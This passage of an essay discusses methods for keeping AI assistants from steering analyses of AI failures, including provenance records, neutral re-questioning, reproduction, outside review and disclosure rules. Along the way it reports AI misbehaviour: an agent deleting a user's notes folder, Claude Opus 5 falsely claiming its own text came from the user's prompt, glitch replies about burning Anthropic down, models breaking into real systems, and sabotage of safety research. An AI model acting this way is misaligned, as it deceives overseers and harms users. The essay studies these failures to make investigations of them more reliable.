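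In the November 2025 version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded to the River Crossing objection by dropping the puzzles with six or more pairs from the analysis. They wrote that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, but did not say that those puzzles had been impossible. A reader who saw only this response might think that the original test had worked and that Apple had refined it.

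Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 1998 that neural networks struggle with problems unlike their training examples. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he dismissed the reply as an error-ridden joke and wrote that what Apple claimed "still looks to be basically correct". He did not mention that the reply was right about River Crossing. His stake in the debate doesn't make him wrong about the reply's other errors, and Apple's researchers may likewise be right that their models failed at much smaller puzzles. In both cases, readers can check the mathematics and should be more careful about what the author chose to emphasize.

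So the standard should be the same, though assistants make it harder to apply. Marcus tells readers about his long-held view, so they can allow for it. An assistant's slant often depends on the user's prompt, which readers usually cannot see.

People's stakes also differ, so a reader can learn something from where Marcus and an enthusiast agree. Analysts who have all consulted the same assistant may agree only because they share its errors, as related graders can. Shared human interests can have the same effect, for instance when everyone investigating a complaint works for the company that sells the product.

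## Ways to keep the assistant from deciding the conclusion

Readers can rarely see how an assistant influenced an analysis, so preventing contamination is mostly up to the author. Each safeguard protects only some of the five stages, and the time required ranges from a few minutes to weeks.

| Stage | Safeguards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Save logs and transcripts before asking for explanations; keep every response, including the dull ones | Minutes for one session; fees and storage for thousands |
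| Explaining | Write an account before the assistant does; put opposite questions to fresh sessions; reproduce the behavior | Up to an hour for the first two; much more for reproduction, which needs a copy of the original setup |
| Naming and framing | Fix the criteria in advance; have people label a random sample | About a day for 100 transcripts at five minutes each |
| Drafting | Record where each claim came from; publish the conversation | Tedious work, and some loss of privacy |
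| Reviewing | Hide who produced the work; use another developer's model; bring in outsiders | Little for a second model; weeks and confidential access for outsiders |

### Records to make before asking

An investigator should copy the session log, conversation and settings before asking the assistant what went wrong, so that the assistant's summary is not the only record.

Saved answers may not show which model wrote them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its software screened prompts on topics such as cybersecurity, and in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Someone who kept only the answers could have blamed Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's mistakes.

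The author should also write a short account of the failure, including what they suspect and how sure they are, before the assistant offers one. Many of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed stopped working out their own views once suggestions appeared, and warnings did not help in a related experiment. Neither study tested writing an account first, however, and writing down a first guess could make the author more attached to it. The author should keep the account in a separate dated file, because the assistant may simply agree with it if they paste it into the chat.

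A provenance record shows which ideas, words and judgments came from the person and which came from the assistant. It is most useful when each entry points to a place where others can check it. The record for the post about the deleted folder might look like this.

| Claim | Where it first appears | Support outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The command deleted the notes folder | Session log, 14:32:07 | The log line and the missing folder |
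| Failed tests made the assistant hasty | Assistant's first explanation | The log shows failed tests, but not their effect |
| The assistant panicked | User's reply | None |
| AI agents panic under pressure | Assistant's draft of the post | None |

This record shows that the user introduced the word "panicked", so it can clear the assistant as well as implicate it.

If the assistant fills in the record, the record becomes one more self-report for authors to check. Tuor had to correct Claude's color coding, and most of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested seldom acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Tuor suggests that chat products could offer color-coded marks that users switch on and off, but sees no economic incentive for companies to build them. Software could reliably mark who typed which words, but it would be much less reliable at marking whose idea the words express.

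Publishing the prompts lets readers look for leading questions, but they also need the assistant's replies to see who first suggested an idea. Authors who have to remove customer data or trade secrets should mark each cut, though readers must then trust them about what they removed.

### A glitch studied through hundreds of replies

In late July 2026, users found that when a message broke off as though more text were coming, Claude Opus 5 often continued the message instead of asking what was missing, sometimes writing as though it were the user. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post, gives one trigger as "see the below" followed by a dash. When users asked Claude why it had written this text, it consistently made the false claim that the text had come from their prompt, which anyone who had saved the conversation could check.

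Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026) describes a much larger test of 1,369 requests. Ten identical messages of three hyphens produced replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens, so a single reply was a poor guide to the usual behavior. The blogger published the test scripts, every raw response, and a hash of each response. A hash is a code that changes if anyone alters the file, so it can reveal later editing, but it cannot prove that the blogger kept every response.

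Claude Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis of its own fault, while the blogger "mostly steered". OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reviewed the findings and recalculated the statistics with its own code, which led the blogger to drop two of the findings.

Claude's involvement did little harm where a test could prove its ideas wrong. When the blogger sent unfinished titles, Claude completed "The Cartographer of" with something absent or lost, such as "Vanished" or "Unwritten", in 10 of 12 replies, but did so in none of 24 replies to "The Cobbler of". Claude suggested that this was just a convention of literary fiction. If so, presenting the title as a short story should have produced more of these endings for other occupations. But "The Blacksmith of" got them in 2 of 12 replies whatever the heading, so the blogger rejected Claude's theory. Samples of 12 can miss a modest effect, but this result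 casts doubt on a large one.

The explanation of the trigger is weaker. The blogger attributes it to the grammar of Markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, lists and dividers. Three hyphens, which make a divider, set off the glitch. But ">" and "1.", which can begin a quotation and a numbered list, did not, while "===" did, although on its own it is ordinary text. The explanation therefore doesn't fit the blogger's own results, yet it was still in the post after GPT-5.6-sol's review. The post doesn't separate Claude's sentences from the blogger's, so readers can't tell who proposed the explanation.

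The blogger also concludes that the glitch did not disable Claude's safety training. The evidence includes another of Claude's descriptions of itself, given in reply to a planted instruction about a hidden personality: "There's no repressed Sydney down there straining against a muzzle."

In *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) disagrees with that conclusion after generating several hundred replies from Claude. In some, Claude planned to burn Anthropic to the ground or spoke as a version of itself without rules. Claude also contradicted itself, answering the same prompt once by saying it was conscious and once by saying it had "no interior". Someone who saw only one of these replies might have found it persuasive. Nicholls, who does not mention using AI to interpret the replies, concludes that they give little reason to believe what the model says about itself.

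Even several hundred replies can be a biased sample. Claude had saved notes on Nicholls's research, much of it about delusions linked to AI, and delusion was the most common theme in the replies. People who shared examples under *Opus 5 Glitch Text* often chose the most interesting ones, as some acknowledged. Measuring how common a theme is requires keeping every reply and using a setup that doesn't suggest the theme.

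From August 2, Nicholls could no longer trigger the glitch reliably in Opus 5, so later investigators have to depend largely on what people saved.

### Checks that an explanation can fail

Investigators should decide what would count for or against an explanation before they see the results. The blogger fixed the list of "absence" words before comparing occupations. Without such a list, an analyst could decide afterwards that "Ash" or "Small Deaths" counted as an absence whenever that helped the theory. It is also better to fix the sample size in advance. The blogger doubled the sample for some occupations after seeing the first results. Choosing which samples to extend can tilt a comparison, though it could hardly explain a gap as large as 10 in 12 against 0 in 24.

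Even in a fresh session, the wording of a question can push the assistant toward an answer. To measure this effect, an investigator could give the log of the deleted-folder session to 20 fresh sessions, asking ten whether the failed tests caused the deletion and ten whether something else did. If the answers depended only on the log, the two shares of "yes" would add up to about 100%, or less if some sessions replied that the log doesn't settle it. If nine of the first ten and eight of the second ten say "yes", the total is 170%, and much of the agreement comes from the wording. Another ten sessions could be asked neutrally to list the possible causes and the evidence for each, though answers that are consistent across all three wordings could still share a mistake.

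When an assistant grades transcripts, the investigator can hide which model produced them. This addresses the kind of bias that Anthropic's label-swap test measures, but the writing style may still identify the model. Nicholls recognized Claude's favorite words, such as "genuinely" and "load-bearing", even when Claude wrote as the user during the glitch, and another model might recognize them too. Paraphrasing the transcripts would hide the style, but it could also remove evidence of the fault.

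People should also label a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the assistant's labels, because AI labeling errors can create or reverse a difference. Even if people find no errors in 100 randomly chosen labels, the true error rate could be about 3%, since that rate would produce an error-free sample about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Among 10,000 transcripts, that would mean 300 wrong labels, which could outnumber the real cases of a rare behavior. People also make mistakes, so a second person should label some of the same transcripts.

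The best evidence about a trigger comes from reproducing the behavior and changing one thing at a time. With no instructions from the developer, Claude responded to three hyphens with a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 attempts. After the blogger added a line telling Claude that it was chatting with a user, it did so in none of 24. With "You are a helpful assistant" instead, it still did so in 9 of 12. Repetition also corrected a mistaken early result. In groups of four runs on Amazon's service, having Claude think as hard as possible seemed to fix the problem, but on Anthropic's own service, 10 of 12 replies were still documents when Claude could decide how much to think and had no other instructions.

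A reproduction of an incident can differ from the original in the most important respect. Anthropic recreated the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The recreated environments were simulated, and the models took harmful actions only after stating this. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

### When several models agree

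GPT-5.6-sol apparently caught errors in the glitch study that Claude had missed. But agreement between models, even from different developers, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share much of their training text. Models that search the web may also read the same analysis of the failure and repeat it. People also repeat earlier analyses. Nicholls took some of the conditions that trigger the glitch from the Austin's Nerdy Things post, so the two accounts are not separate discoveries of those conditions.

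Suppose a model names a certain cause 80% of the time when it is the real cause and 20% of the time when it isn't. One model's answer is then 4:1 evidence for that cause. If three models name it independently, the evidence is

0.8³ / 0.2³ = 0.512 / 0.008 = 64 to 1.

If all three repeat a single article that is equally reliable, the evidence is still only 4 to 1. An investigator who thinks there is a 50% chance that they share a source should average the two cases:

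(0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.656 / 0.104, or about 6.3 to 1.

Starting from even odds, the investigator should be about 86% confident, compared with 98% if the models were known to be independent. These figures are invented, but they show that even the possibility of a shared source can remove most of the value of agreement.

Investigators can reduce contamination by turning off web search and withholding earlier analyses. They can also ask about evidence that no published account covers, such as a log they have altered themselves. These steps don't remove what the models learned from the same training text. Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement, because it shows investigators where to look.

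### METR and Simula

Outside reviewers can catch faults in the evidence that a company's own staff and models have accepted. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development (R&D) was very low. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

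The argument relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff, and METR obtained the questions. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. METR also objected to the wording, including a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low estimates.

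Anthropic followed up with the five of the 16 employees who first gave a higher answer. If follow-up questions lead some people to change their minds, asking only those who gave worrying answers can move the result in just one direction. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. If models ran every experiment while people chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enough to be dangerous. So showing that Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a researcher did not rule out that risk.

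METR's original review contained another significant objection, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had reported that none of the five participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR removed this objection and a minor one from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR recommends the original review, which assesses the report as METR received it.

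METR accepted the low estimate of risk because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 lacked the necessary abilities, and the model had been public for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. So Anthropic's conclusion could be right even though its report had not established it. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated this risk low but with "noticeably less conviction", because its best task-based tests were no longer informative.

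Under the terms of METR's access, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The versions were completed about seven weeks after the official review started.

Simula worked from published system cards, so it did not need Anthropic's permission. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of these results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use.

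Simula also criticized the card for reporting declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling self-harm. Simula found comparable problems in the documents from OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about competing models and about test material that had leaked into training.

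Neither METR nor Simula examined the documents that Claude reviewed, so their findings cannot show whether people or Claude make better reviewers. Outside reviewers may also use assistants, and should keep the same records.

### What disclosure rules cover

Most disclosure rules concern who wrote the text, but an assistant can determine a conclusion without writing any of it. The *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, addresses this best. It requires authors to disclose AI help with proposing hypotheses, developing conceptual frameworks, analyzing qualitative data and interpreting results, but only recommends disclosing help with drafting and brainstorming. Hypotheses often begin in brainstorming, so authors could disagree about which rule applies.

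Two other large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, have taken different approaches. NeurIPS (2025) asked authors to describe how they used language models if that use was an important part of their method. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS (2026) required the text to be substantially human-written and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. ICML's *LLM Policy* applies to people who review papers. One version bans reviewers from using language models, while the other lets reviewers use them to explain a paper or polish a review but not to judge the work.

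arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, emphasizes responsibility. Authors may use AI, but they answer for everything they submit. In May 2026, as Research Information reported, arXiv warned that clear evidence of unchecked AI output could bring a one-year ban. Invented references are the kind of evidence it has in mind.

LessWrong, a forum with many posts on AI safety, has required labeled blocks for AI text since March 2026. *New LessWrong Editor!* applies this rule to human text that a model has substantially edited, but not to an argument developed with a model's help if the author writes it in their own words. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from using AI text at all.

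In July 2026, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum stopped requiring users to disclose AI help. According to the *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), some users had disclosed trivial help, while others had posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. The forum now labels posts automatically using Pangram, a program that estimates how much of the text AI wrote.

Nogueira and Rein explained in *Chatbots* (2024) that academic publishers generally refuse to accept chatbots as authors but are vaguer about citing them. They argue that authors should disclose chatbot use but not cite chatbots as sources, because readers cannot reproduce the output or trace where it came from. The American Psychological Association had proposed a citation format based on the one for software.

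The table applies some of these rules to an author who takes an explanation from an assistant and writes it up entirely in their own words.

| Rule | Would it reveal the assistant's role? |
|---|---|
| ICLR's required disclosure | Yes, if the author complies |
| NeurIPS's 2025 rule on methods | Only if the help was an important part of the method |
| NeurIPS's 2026 rule for position papers | No, because a person wrote the text |
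| arXiv's one-year ban | No, unless the author left obvious errors |
| LessWrong's labeled blocks | No |
| The EA Forum's automatic labels | No |

A commenter on the EA Forum policy objected that someone could follow an AI's erroneous reasoning and restate it in their own words.

Honest authors may also disclose too little because they have forgotten where an idea came from, as many participants did in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues. A LessWrong moderator was surprised by how badly people judge whether they stand behind AI-assisted text as if they had written it themselves. Even a complete disclosure doesn't show whether the assistant changed the conclusion. "We used Claude to interpret the results" is much less useful than "Claude suggested that failed tests caused the deletion, and we reran the session without them." In its sample statement, ICLR asks for some of this detail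 by having authors explain how they checked AI-assisted work.

### A ban or structured use

The simplest safeguard is to ban AI help in analyses of AI failures. A ban would remove both the assistant's suggestions and the author's uncertainty about how much those suggestions influenced the analysis. The NeurIPS chairs thought that excessive AI writing has little benefit in argumentative papers and can depart from what the authors meant. LessWrong's policy raises a similar concern that an author asked to defend a confident sentence may realize they never believed it.

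Enforcing a ban would be a serious problem, however. Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's penalty but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Nogueira and Rein argue that unenforceable rules send the wrong signal. A private conversation in which an AI suggested an explanation is even harder to detect than AI text, so a ban might lead authors to hide such conversations and leave readers with less information.

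A ban would also exclude useful work. Claude found the command that wiped a user's Mac, and an assistant can run hundreds of tests that a person working alone would probably never attempt.

For most investigations, structured use makes more sense than a ban. An assistant can search records, run tests agreed in advance and raise objections, because people can check the results. It should not be the first to explain the failure, the only one to sort the evidence or the only source of evidence about its own motives. This resembles ICML's more permissive policy, which allows help with reading and writing but leaves the judgment to a person. Authors could ignore these limits, as they could a ban, but readers could check the transcripts and test results. A ban is more reasonable where readers want the author's own judgment, as in a position paper or an eyewitness statement.

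### The deleted folder, with a protocol

The user whose notes disappeared could have investigated as follows. The first four steps might take an hour, and the fifth is worth doing only if the user wants to make a claim about the cause.

1. **Save the evidence.** The user copies the log, the conversation, the settings and the name of the model before asking the assistant why it deleted the folder.
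2. **Write an account.** In a separate file, the user writes: "I asked it to clear `~/project/tmp`. At 14:32:07 it ran `rm -rf ~/project/notes`. Some tests had failed earlier. I suspect they had something to do with it, but I'm not sure."
3. **Ask fresh sessions.** The user gives the log to several new sessions and asks neutrally what each command did and which causes the log allows. They all identify the wrong path, which the user confirms in the log. Other sessions receive the opposite questions about the failed tests. Most agree with whatever the question suggests, so the user disregards their answers about the cause.
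4. **Trace each claim.** The provenance record shows that "panicked" came from the user and has no support in the log. The user removes it, along with the general claim about AI agents.
5. **Rerun the session.** Using a disposable copy of the project and the same model, the user repeats the request 20 times after failed tests and 20 times after passed ones, having decided in advance to count wrong paths. Suppose the assistant chooses a wrong path four times in the first group and three times in the second. This gives no sign that the failed tests mattered, although samples this small would usually miss even a rise from 15% to 35%.

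The user then writes the post and asks a friend to compare it with the log:

"I asked a coding assistant to clear my temporary files, and it deleted my notes folder instead. The log shows that it used the wrong path. In 40 reruns on a copy of the project, it chose a wrong path seven times, about as often after tests passed as after they failed. I don't know why it does this. Checking the path before each deletion would have saved my notes. I used the assistant to read the log and run the tests, and I've attached the log, the prompts and the replies."
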